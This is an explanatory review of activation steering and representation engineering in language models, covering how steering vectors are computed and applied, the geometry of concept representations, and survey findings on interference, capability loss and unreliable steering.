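# Representation engineering and its limits: interference between concepts, lost capability and missing guarantees in activation steering

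## What it means to steer a model by its activations

Representation engineering is a family of techniques for controlling large language models by changing how they represent concepts internally. A developer first finds the pattern of internal numbers that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens that pattern. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) define the field by these two steps, identification and control, in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. The developer can change the model's weights, which are fixed after training, or its activations, which the model computes afresh for each piece of text. Activation steering is the branch that changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone.

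In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) had a language model continue the words "I hate you because". Without steering, it produced an insult. The researchers then computed a list of numbers from the model's activations on the words "Love" and "Hate" and added it to the activations on the original prompt. With the same prompt and weights, the model now continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

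### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It writes by repeating this prediction, adding one token each time. Most current models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers; GPT-3 has 96. Before the first layer, the model converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In each layer, the attention part moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens to the vector of the current one, and the feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

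Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth in the network, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. Whatever a layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them removes it.

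In steering, an activation is the vector that a layer computes for one token, and researchers commonly take it from the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an older model used in much of the early work, this vector has 1,600 numbers. The length ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in some large ones.

This design makes steering easy to carry out. Every layer adds a vector to the stream, and a researcher can do the same halfway through the network. Later layers receive only the sum, with no record of which part the researcher added.

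### What counts as a concept

Wehner and colleagues use the word "concept" broadly, for any feature that a human can understand, including behaviours, tasks, entities, pieces of knowledge and personality traits. Writing in a certain style, refusing harmful requests, translating into Spanish and treating a particular statement as true are all concepts in this sense.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) separates concepts in a narrow sense, such as truthfulness or morality, from functions, which are processes the model carries out, such as lying or seeking power. To find a narrow concept, Zou and colleagues show the model a text and ask how much of the concept the text contains. To find a function, they record the model's activations in a run where it performs the process and a run where it does not, and compare the two. A model's representation of dishonesty in a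 story it is judging may differ from its activations when it produces a falsehood itself, so a researcher who wants to control lying has reason to use the second procedure.

### Concepts as directions

A vector of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how much each number changes relative to the others. One might rise slightly while another falls and a third stays the same. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions, so how far an activation extends along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present.

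In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) also explain that the contributions of several features add up. They illustrate this with older work on word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", gives the vector for "queen". Gender and royalty behave there like separate quantities that one can add and subtract. A steering vector, a single direction that a researcher adds to the activations, depends on the same arithmetic.

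In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, from a strong form, that all of them are. They find much better support for the weak form. Its standard supporting examples are truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found a direction for each.

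The best-known case against the strong form is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They counted a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift could split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. One candidate was the days of the week, which lay in calendar order around a circle.

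A circle can appear in a plot of a model's activations without the model using it, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the models do. They posed 49 problems of the form "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. They then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the problems, so finding such a shape inside a model does not establish that the model can compute with it.

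If a model represents the days of the week as a circle, no single steering vector can move every day to the next, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the circle is linear in a looser sense, since it lies in a low-dimensional subspace. A method that works with planes instead of lines could therefore handle it.

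Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, confirmed the circular layout of the weekdays but found that it behaves like seven separate states. When they moved an activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. Earlier researchers had seen smooth changes, but they had steered close to the output, where few layers remain to amplify or suppress a difference.

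Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the stretches of the ring between days stand for times of day, as Engels and colleagues had suggested. Steering halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. A push of the same size along a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So in a short sentence that contains both a day and a time, the time responds to a single direction, as expected under the weak form, but the day does not.

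Weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a continuous concept such as colour would behave differently. Their result still matters for gradually increasing the strength of a steering vector, because equal steps in activation space need not produce equal steps in behaviour, and a point midway between two meaningful activations may not be a meaningful input to later layers.

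The dispute over linearity is partly about definitions. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe a model's representation of the board during a game as highly non-linear, whereas Engels and colleagues list Othello board positions among the features that one-dimensional directions have captured successfully. Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out, in their work on superposition, that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Success in steering one concept is therefore weak evidence that steering will work for another.

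### More concepts than dimensions

Even when every concept has its own direction, the directions may not be independent. A space with 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model plausibly represents far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in the extra concepts by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, so the directions overlap a little.

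Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks, which they trained to compress artificial features and then recover them. In one case, the network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

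When features overlap, an active feature also looks like slight activity in its neighbours. This interference stays small as long as few features are active at once, and the non-linear steps in a network can filter out small amounts of noise. Steering can disturb both conditions, because it may insert a direction on text where the concept would normally be absent, and at a strength the network does not normally produce. Bartoszcze and colleagues therefore warn that an intervention on one representation may change others and reduce the model's capabilities and coherence, and that several interventions at once may reinforce or cancel one another.

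The demonstration comes from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of it carries over to real ones. It provides a mechanism by which steering could have side effects, but only experiments on working language models can show how large those effects are.

### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes the text that goes into a model, and fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on new examples. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. An operator can switch it on or off for each request and adjust the steering strength, the number that multiplies the vector before it is added. Turner and colleagues made a vector from only two short prompts, with no training. They also suspect that steering can produce behaviour that prompts cannot. For example,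 a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might be capable of eloquent mathematical prose, yet no prompt would bring it out because nothing in the training text combined the two. This remains a conjecture. The main practical drawback is that steering requires the ability to read and alter a model's internals, which a customer who only sends text to a company's model does not have. Developers can use all three approaches together.

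### Origins

Steering by vector arithmetic is older than chatbots. Image-generation researchers had found a direction that corresponds to smiles and could shift pictures along it. For language, Turner and colleagues cite two earlier methods. The Plug-and-Play Language Model of 2020 used a separate classifier to push a model's activations towards a desired attribute. Work from 2022 extracted steering vectors from an unmodified model, but had to run a new optimisation for each vector.

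Turner and colleagues introduced a method without optimisation, called activation addition. It records a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set from the other and adds a multiple of the difference to the activations on a new prompt. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, over 90% of the continuations contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. The same paper gives early evidence that steering can make text less fluent. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out abusive text, steering lowered the average toxicity score of the model OPT from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised its disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8.

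A few months later, Zou and colleagues named the field and widened its scope. They contrasted their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from the bottom up through individual neurons and the circuits they form. Representation engineering starts from patterns across many neurons, and they modelled it on a school of cognitive neuroscience that explains thought in the same way. They combined reading representations, for instance to detect that a model is lying, with controlling them, two activities that earlier steering work had mostly kept separate. They also included methods that tune the model itself. In their main demonstration, they increased a model's honesty without labelled examples, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

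### Three weaknesses and an open question

Wehner and colleagues still list managing several concepts, preserving performance and ensuring reliability as unsolved challenges, although early results like these made steering look precise, with few side effects. These challenges correspond to three weaknesses. The first is interference, where steering one concept changes others. For example, a vector meant to make a model more agreeable might also make it less truthful. The second is capability degradation, a loss of fluency, knowledge, reasoning or the ability to follow instructions. The third is the lack of a guarantee that steering will work on a given input. A vector that works on average may have no effect on a particular input, or may push the behaviour the opposite way, in which case researchers call the input anti-steerable.

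How much these weaknesses matter depends on the application. A company that wants its chatbot to sound warmer can tolerate some cold replies. A hospital that needs a model never to reveal a patient's records has a hard constraint, because even one leak is a failure, however well the model behaves otherwise. We don't yet know whether activation steering can ever be relied on to meet such a constraint.

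## The pipeline from finding a concept to controlling the output

To steer a model, a researcher needs an object that stands for a concept and a rule for using it. Wehner and colleagues call these the concept operator and the steering function. In their framework, operationalisation means choosing a mathematical form for the operator, identification means computing the operator from the model's activations, and control means applying the steering function to new activations or to the weights. A researcher who chooses a vector as the form, for instance, assumes that the model represents the concept as a direction. Each step depends on a similar assumption, and an error in one step carries over into the next.

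Sentiment, or how positive or negative a text is, is a good concept to follow through the pipeline because mistakes with it do little harm and researchers have studied it closely. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that a single direction captures most of it across a range of models. Removing that direction eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews.

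### Reading a concept from contrasting texts

The most direct way to identify a concept is to compare the model's activations on texts that differ in that concept. Wehner and colleagues call this input reading. For sentiment, a researcher might write contrastive pairs such as "The soup was delicious" and "The soup was disgusting". These differ only in sentiment, so subtracting one activation from the other should cancel everything else. Unrelated positive and negative texts can be easier to collect, but they may also differ in topic, style or length.

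Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, matched the pairs more closely still. Their method, contrastive activation addition, uses multiple-choice questions. Both inputs in a pair contain the same question and the same two answers, labelled A and B, and differ only in the letter at the end. For sentiment, the question might ask for an opinion of a meal, with one favourable and one unfavourable answer. The researchers record the activation at the final letter for hundreds of pairs. The letter itself also affects the activation, so Wehner and colleagues stress that researchers should randomise the order of the answers.

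In a method they call linear artificial tomography, Zou and colleagues ask a model about a text using a prompt that ends mid-sentence, after words such as "The amount of happiness is". They record the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough, and they need no labels.

The researcher also has to decide which layer to read. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best, and in the 13B model the best layer was usually 14 or 15. In their plots, the activations always separated by answer letter but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the network, which may explain why very early layers fail. A full search over layers and strengths is slow, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026)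 tries to shorten it by measuring how cleanly the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction.

The choice of token also matters, because a model may store sentiment at tokens other than the emotional words. In the film-review experiment, nearly half of the lost accuracy came from removing the sentiment direction only at commas, where the model had stored a summary of the sentiment so far.

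Some of these choices have little evidence to guide them. Wehner and colleagues found that no prompt format or token position was clearly best. Averaging over several tokens gave better results in some cases, but they also cite Braun and colleagues, who saw no clear difference between using the last token of the question and using the answer token.

### From activations to a vector

Contrastive activation addition uses the difference in means. With N pairs, where aᵢ⁺ is the activation on the positive text of pair i and aᵢ⁻ the activation on the negative text, the steering vector is

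v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Activation addition, the earlier method of Turner and colleagues, uses the same calculation with a single pair. Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise from any one pair.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, and the first measured how positive a text was. Two positive texts give (3,1) and (5,1), and two negative texts give (1,1) and (1,3). The averages are (4,1) and (1,2), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (3,−1).

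Suppose the second number represents the length of the text. Both positive texts were short and one of the negative texts was long, so the vector points towards shorter text as well as the positive sentiment the researcher wanted. If the long complaint had been as short as the other texts, its activation would have been (1,1) and the vector would have been (3,0), which has no length component.

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which of the thousands of numbers in a vector come from accidental patterns in the data. One way to find out is to add such a pattern deliberately. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) plants an unrelated topic in the data and measures the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the direction of that topic. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the two-number model,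 the cosine similarity between v and the length direction is about −0.32.

A researcher can also train a linear probe, a classifier that learns a weight for each number in the activation, and use the weights as the steering vector instead of the difference between averages. For the four texts above, the probe that leaves the widest gap between the two groups has the direction (1,0). It gives length no weight because one negative text was as short as the positive ones. If that text had been longer, with the activation (1,2), the same kind of probe would have had the direction (2,−1), which includes length. A probe therefore avoids an accidental correlate only if the data contain counterexamples. According to Wehner and colleagues, Im and Li also object that a probe provides a direction but not the size of the shift from negative to positive.

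Zou and colleagues mainly use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They apply it to the differences between paired activations. In the example, the differences (2,0) and (4,−2) vary along (1,−1), which is not the direction from negative to positive. When Zou and colleagues extract functions, they reverse the sign of every other difference. The points become (−2,0) and (4,−2), which vary along (3,−1), the same direction as v. The method doesn't determine which end of the line is positive, so in one experiment they used 25 labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer.

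This choice has the most evidence behind it of any in the pipeline. Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that compared ways of calculating the vector, and difference in means performed best in six of them. Probe weights seemed to come next, and principal component analysis tended to do worse. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) likewise finds nothing in the literature to suggest that other calculations beat difference in means. But Im and Li found that difference in means was best on multiple-choice questions and only equalled probes on long answers, and that it did the most damage on inputs that were already positive. The example shows how this could happen, since adding v to the positive text (5,1) gives (8,0), well beyond any of the original texts.

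Inference-time intervention, another method from 2023, steers individual attention heads, several of which work separately in each layer. It trains a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones and steers only the heads with the most accurate probes, each with its own vector. For sentiment, the probes would separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Wehner and colleagues describe the vectors as the weights of the probes, whereas Panickssery and colleagues and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describe them as differences in means, with the probes used only to choose the heads.

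### Misspecified and correlated concepts

All these calculations depend on the texts the researcher chooses. If the texts activate something other than what the researcher intended, the concept is misspecified. Wehner and colleagues give the example of instructing a model to be honest, which may activate a representation of "the human wants me to be honest" without affecting the model's own honesty. Similarly, a vector derived from an instruction to write cheerfully might make the model talk about cheerfulness, or behave as if someone had asked for it.

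A correlated concept varies with the intended one, as length did in the example. Adding more pairs doesn't help if they all share the correlation. Multiple-choice pairs have a version of this problem, because the vector may capture how the question encodes its answers. To check for this, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the vector, layer, position and strength before testing the vector on any answer encoding. It also uses random vectors of the same magnitude as a control, since any sufficiently large push might change a model's answer. In 2025, Wehner and colleagues considered both failures plausible but thought that direct evidence was still missing.

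### Searching for a vector that changes the output

A vector that separates positive from negative texts may not make a model write positive text. Output optimisation searches directly for a vector that does. The researcher adds a trial vector to the activations, scores the output, and uses gradient descent to adjust the vector in small steps until the score improves. The model's weights stay frozen. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering software EasySteer, call this learning-based steering, and they call methods that compute a vector from recorded activations analysis-based steering.

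Bi-directional preference optimisation, for example, uses pairs of desired and undesired responses to optimise a vector so that adding it makes the desired response more likely and subtracting it makes that response less likely. Training on friendly and unfriendly replies to the same customer would produce a sentiment vector. Wehner and colleagues report that Hernandez and colleagues penalised changes to the model's other predictions in order to limit side effects. A vector can also fit its training examples too closely. Subramani and colleagues optimised a separate vector for each sentence, and these vectors did not generalise to other inputs.

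Representation fine-tuning optimises more than a single vector. In LoReFT, its best-known form, a small module projects the activation onto a low-dimensional subspace, multiplies the projection by a matrix and adds a vector. The module then projects the result back and adds it to the original activation. Researchers train the module on examples of the output they want. This is close to ordinary fine-tuning, and Wehner and colleagues place such methods on a spectrum between steering and fine-tuning.

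Several papers report that output optimisation beats input reading, but the same papers proposed the output optimisation methods they tested. Wehner and colleagues found only two comparisons they considered unbiased. Input reading was better at steering sentiment in one, and output optimisation was better at steering concrete topics in the other. The better method may therefore depend on the concept.

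### Learning many features at once

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of a model's activations, without choosing a concept beforehand. It converts each activation into a much longer list of features and then reconstructs the activation from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so only a few features are active on any one text. Researchers hope to separate the overlapping directions that superposition produces, so that each feature represents one concept a human can understand.

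The researcher still has to find out what each feature stands for. Usually, a person or another language model labels a feature based on the texts on which it is most active. A feature that is most active on delighted restaurant reviews, for example, would look like a sentiment feature. Wehner and colleagues report that Durmus and colleagues found that these texts do not always predict what happens when a researcher strengthens the feature. A safer test is to strengthen the feature and read the output.

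To steer, the researcher can convert each activation into features, raise the sentiment feature and convert the result back. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the model loses some capability even before the feature changes. The researcher can instead use the feature's direction as an ordinary steering vector.

An engineer may find no sparse autoencoder feature for the concept they want. For steering, two papers in the survey found these features more effective than input reading, and one found them less effective. On AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, they did worse than LoReFT and class averages but better than probes and principal components. Combining the approaches, such as by using a sparse autoencoder to refine a difference in means, looks promising, but there is little evidence for it.

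### Choosing a mathematical form

A steering vector moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. In the two-number model, adding v to the negative texts (1,1) and (1,3) gives (4,0) and (4,2). Their average is now (4,1), the same as that of the positive texts, but neither shifted point matches a positive text.

An affine operator multiplies the activation by a matrix and then adds a vector, so it can move different activations differently. For example, it could set the new first number to the old second number plus 2, and the new second number to 1. This sends (1,1) to (3,1) and (1,3) to (5,1), which are the two positive texts. But it does so by turning length into sentiment, so a longer complaint becomes a more positive review. With so few examples, the operator's extra flexibility lets it fit a coincidence in the data. According to Wehner and colleagues, Krasheninnikov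 and Krueger found a related trade-off in a toy classification task, where more expressive steering functions achieved better peak performance but simpler ones worked with less data.

Researchers have proposed several matrix operators. MiMiC transforms activations to match the average and covariance of the positive activations, where covariance describes how an activation's components vary together. A conceptor is a matrix that scales an activation along the directions in which examples of the concept vary most. Spectral editing of activations keeps the directions that vary with positive examples and removes those that vary with negative ones. Its non-linear version maps the activation into another space, edits it there and maps it back.

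Wehner and colleagues conclude that matrices tend to steer more effectively than vectors, but sometimes require more computation or produce worse text. They cite two direct comparisons between linear and non-linear versions of a method. The non-linear version was more effective in both, though in one it also reduced capability more. Much of this evidence comes from the people who proposed the operators, and there is far less of it than there is for difference in means.

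Steering with a single vector assumes that one direction represents the concept well enough. This assumption may fail for sentiment, because one direction was found to capture most of the concept but not all of it. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether the way a text uses sentiment changes how the model represents it. The paper separates a direction that all uses share from a remainder that depends on the use, and describes the remainder with small subspaces. If the remainder affects behaviour, a single vector will suit some uses of sentiment better than others.

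When a concept lies on a curve, steering in a straight line can move the model's activations off it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as what day comes four days after Monday to compare straight steps with steps along a manifold, a curved surface fitted to the model's activations. Steps along the manifold produced outputs closer to those of the unsteered model. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for steering a model's predictions towards target distributions of numbers, with straight steps taking the predictions far from the target. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a way to learn the surface from data.

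Gupta and colleagues found separate weekday states, which suggests that a fitted curve can also be the wrong shape. There may not be a single correct operator either. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, cited by Wehner and colleagues, found 800 orthogonal vectors that each steered a model towards writing code.

### Changing the activations

The most popular steering function is addition. For an activation a, a steering vector v and a steering strength α, the new activation is

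a′ = a + αv

With α = 0.5, the activation (2,2) becomes (3.5,1.5). The text should become more positive and, because of the flaw in the vector, shorter. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction, so α = −0.5 gives (0.5,2.5).

Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they measured the average probability the model gave to the answer matching each behaviour. For a preference for immediate over delayed rewards, this probability rose from 0.49 to 0.66 when they added the vector and fell to 0.44 when they subtracted it. For flattery of the user, adding the vector slightly lowered the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

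Adding a vector changes the model's activations in the same way whatever the prompt. Xu and colleagues added a happiness vector to a model that was asked to comfort Alice, whose dog had died. The model began by saying how sorry it was, then described losing a pet as "a very special and joyful occasion". Some methods therefore steer the model only on selected inputs.

Zou and colleagues propose a contrast vector that depends on the input. They run the same input with two opposing prompts, such as requests for a cheerful and a gloomy reply, and use the difference between the activations as the vector. This worked considerably better than a fixed vector, but the extra runs slow the model down. The vectors must also be calculated layer by layer, because changing an early layer alters the activations that later vectors depend on.

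Zou and colleagues also describe a piece-wise function that adds the vector when a·v is positive and subtracts it when a·v is negative. The product a·v measures how far the activation already leans towards the concept, so this function makes positive text more positive and negative text more negative.

To remove a concept, a researcher can subtract the part of the activation that lies along v:

a′ = a − ((a·v)/(v·v))v

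For (2,2) and (3,−1), a·v is 4 and v·v is 10, so the function subtracts 0.4v, which is (1.2,−0.4). The result, (0.8,2.4), has no component along v, but some sentiment remains and length has risen from 2 to 2.4. The clean vector (3,0) would have given (0,2), removing the sentiment and leaving length unchanged. So a correlated concept can make removal incomplete and also cause a side effect.

No steering function is clearly best. According to Wehner and colleagues, Chu and colleagues found projection more effective than addition, while Luo and colleagues found the opposite, but also that addition did more harm to the model's capabilities. There is better evidence on timing. The effect of steering fades as the model writes, so steering at every token works better than steering only at the first, but it also does more harm to the text. Researchers generally assume that steering many layers is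 more effective than steering one, but Wehner and colleagues knew of no experiment that proves it.

The arithmetic itself slows the model only slightly. When Xu and colleagues added vectors at all 28 layers of a small model on long texts, speed fell 6.5%, from 7,562 to 7,074 tokens per second. They used vectors of zeros so that the length of the output would not change.

### Building the change into the weights

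A researcher who wants the same change on every input can make it permanent. This is simplest when the change is adding αv. Many layers end by adding a fixed vector called a bias, so adding αv to the bias has the same effect as adding αv to the layer's output each time the model runs.

Removal works in a similar way. If a weight matrix W writes to the residual stream, the researcher replaces it with

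W′ = W − (v vᵀ W)/(v·v)

Here v vᵀ is the matrix formed by multiplying v by its own transpose. The output of the new matrix W′ has no component along v, whatever the input. If W would have produced (2,2), W′ produces (0.8,2.4), as before. The edit changes only that one matrix, so other parts of the model can still add a component along v unless the researcher edits them too.

In low-rank representation adaptation, Zou and colleagues train low-rank adapters on the attention weights. Each adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a larger weight matrix. For each instruction and response in an ordinary dataset, they run the original model with a neutral prompt and with two opposing prompts. The difference between the activations on the opposing prompts is the contrast vector, and they add a multiple of it to the activation on the neutral prompt to get a target. In the two-number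 model, the target for (2,2) might be (3.5,1.5). They train the adapters to bring the adapted model's activations on the neutral prompt as close as possible to the target, ignoring all tokens before the response. After training, they can merge the adapters into the weights, so the model runs at its normal speed.

It remains unclear whether changing weights works better than changing activations. Wehner and colleagues discuss only one direct comparison, in which Wang and colleagues found that their weight-editing method had a stronger effect but reduced output quality more.

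### Leaving the natural range

Control also depends on how well the later layers handle an activation that no text produced. For example, adding 3v to (2,2) gives (11,−1), which would represent a text of negative length. The later layers never received such an input in training.

The steering strength alone does not show how far an activation has moved. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) explains that the typical size of an activation changes with depth and from model to model, so a strength of 2 may be mild in one layer and extreme in another. Dividing the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer corrects for this. For 0.5v and (2,2), the ratio is about 0.56. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that in practice the added vector often needs to be at least as long as the activation itself, which is a ratio of 1 or more.

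*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for a realistically initialised model, a random steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt could produce. The researchers argue that this extends to trained models and to vectors from a difference in means. However, even a shift too small to matter will almost always have this effect, because prompts are finite strings of tokens and activation space is continuous. The theorem does not measure how far the steered activation lies from the nearest one that a prompt could produce.

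The output probably depends on how far steering moves an activation from the region where natural activations lie. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it moves from that region. Panickssery and colleagues limited their steering strengths because larger ones made the text worse. The problem may be small at moderate strengths. According to Wehner and colleagues, van der Weij and colleagues found that steering shifted the distribution of activations only slightly.

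Later layers may also repair some of the disturbance. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) hypothesizes that natural activations lie in separate basins and that successive layers pull a disturbed activation back into one. A weak push would then have little effect, and steering would work only once it moved the activation into a different basin. Some researchers make the repair themselves by rescaling the activation to its normal length after adding the vector. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* trains a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise, on a language model's activations. The noise-removal process starts partway through, from the steered activation, and is meant to return the activation to the natural range while keeping the concept that steering added.

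## What the literature surveys counted and concluded

Researchers have tried many steering pipelines on many concepts but have seldom compared the pipelines with each other. Two surveys from 2025 review these trials. Wehner and colleagues, writing in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, counted how often steering worked and how often it beat other ways of controlling a model. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe about 40 techniques and discuss their drawbacks, but do not count results.

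### How the counting survey was made

Wehner and colleagues started from three early papers by Turner and colleagues, Zou and colleagues, and the team behind inference-time intervention. They looked for later papers that cited these three, ran keyword searches, and checked the citations of the relevant papers they found. They included only papers that carried out both identification and control on a trained language model, which excluded research that only interprets models and methods that alter the input embeddings or output probabilities.

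The survey draws on more than 130 papers, and its statistics on research practice come from 87 papers. Wehner and colleagues searched the literature systematically in September 2024 and claim full coverage only up to the end of August 2024. They used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help extract information, but read every paper and checked the model's answers themselves.

### Which concepts researchers managed to steer

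For each type of concept, Wehner and colleagues counted the papers in which steering succeeded and those in which it failed. A paper may be counted in more than one row, because it can cover several types of concept.

| Type of concept | Example | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level behavioural characteristics | Honesty | 56 | 8 |
| Tasks | Classifying a text | 11 | 4 |
| Language and style | Sentiment | 10 | 0 |
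| Knowledge and beliefs | What year the model takes it to be | 9 | 1 |
| Content | Talking about weddings | 8 | 0 |
| Values, goals and ethical principles | Utilitarian reasoning | 7 | 1 |
| Linguistic or grammatical features | Verb conjugation | 6 | 0 |

Tasks have the highest failure rate, at 4 out of 15, compared with 8 out of 64 for behavioural characteristics. With so few papers on tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

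A second count covers the concepts that at least five papers had steered. Truthfulness has 17 successful experiments and 1 failure, harmfulness 17 and 0, and toxicity 16 and 0. Fairness, refusal, sentiment and privacy bring the total to 83 successes and 2 failures. Success here means a significant improvement over the unsteered model on some measure of the concept. For example, an experiment that reduced the share of toxic replies from 10% to 6% could count as a success despite the remaining toxic replies, and even if the model had become worse at arithmetic.

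Failures seem more common with less popular concepts. Wehner and colleagues mention one failed attempt to uncover and steer deception, and another to make a model's written reasoning match how it reached its decisions. On sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, they cite three papers that steered it successfully and two that could not reproduce the effect. These counts don't explain how the experiments differed.

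### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Wehner and colleagues also collected papers that compared steering with prompting, fine-tuning or decoding methods, which adjust the probabilities of the next token without changing the activations. They averaged the results across each paper's tasks and, if a paper tested several competing methods of the same kind, used the best one. Each paper counted as one win, tie or loss for steering on how well steering controlled the concept and, if the paper measured it, another on how much general capability the model kept.

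| Steering compared with | Control: better / equal / worse | Capability kept: better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 / 0 / 7 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 / 3 / 5 | 8 / 2 / 1 |
| Decoding methods | 5 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 0 |

The numbers do not quite match the survey's text. The prompting row adds up to 25 papers, with steering ahead in 72% of them, but the text gives 24 papers and 75%. The appendix that lists these papers names only 19 different ones. The fine-tuning row adds up to 26 papers, but the text gives 25. These discrepancies do not change which method is ahead, but the percentages are approximate.

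Wehner and colleagues conclude from these counts that steering controls behaviour more effectively than all three alternatives and with less loss of capability. The evidence that steering loses less capability is weak when it is compared with prompting, because only 7 papers measured capability and steering did better in 4. The evidence is stronger for fine-tuning, where steering did better in 8 of 11.

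The fine-tuning result also depends on which methods count as steering. Wehner and colleagues include LoReFT and bi-directional preference optimisation, so some of the comparisons are between two kinds of training. Steering did better than fine-tuning in every comparison that used fewer than 500 examples, which is some evidence that it needs less data.

Four papers combined steering with prompting, fine-tuning or a decoding method, and all four found that the combination gave more control than either method alone. Researchers typically tested combinations when steering had not outperformed the other method, so steering may be worth adding even where it performs worse on its own.

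### Low impact on capabilities, and a list of deteriorations

Wehner and colleagues list a low impact on capabilities among the advantages of representation engineering, and write that developers can use it in production without sacrificing model quality. Later in the survey, they report that it generally reduces language modelling ability and makes the generated text less varied and of lower quality. They add that steered models can be worse at following instructions and that stronger steering does more damage.

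The two passages are easier to reconcile if "low" means low compared with fine-tuning, since the first passage refers to the comparisons in the table. Wehner and colleagues also describe the loss as rather small in the second passage. But a method that does less damage than fine-tuning can still do too much for a particular product. Both passages cite as evidence a paper by Stickland and colleagues, who propose a way to fine-tune a model so that steering harms it less. This suggests that the low impact depends partly on such precautions.

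Wehner and colleagues name several other ways in which steering fails:

- Steering several concepts at once weakens the effect and costs more capability.
- Interference can affect safety. Making a model happier also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.
- A vector computed from short answers may not control long texts, and there is little evidence on conversations with several turns.
- A vector works less well when the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, differs from the one used to compute it.
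- A small change in settings can cause a large drop in performance.
- Some concepts do not respond to steering at all, and even those that do can have anti-steerable inputs.
- A vector may capture only part of a complex concept such as honesty, which takes different forms in different contexts.

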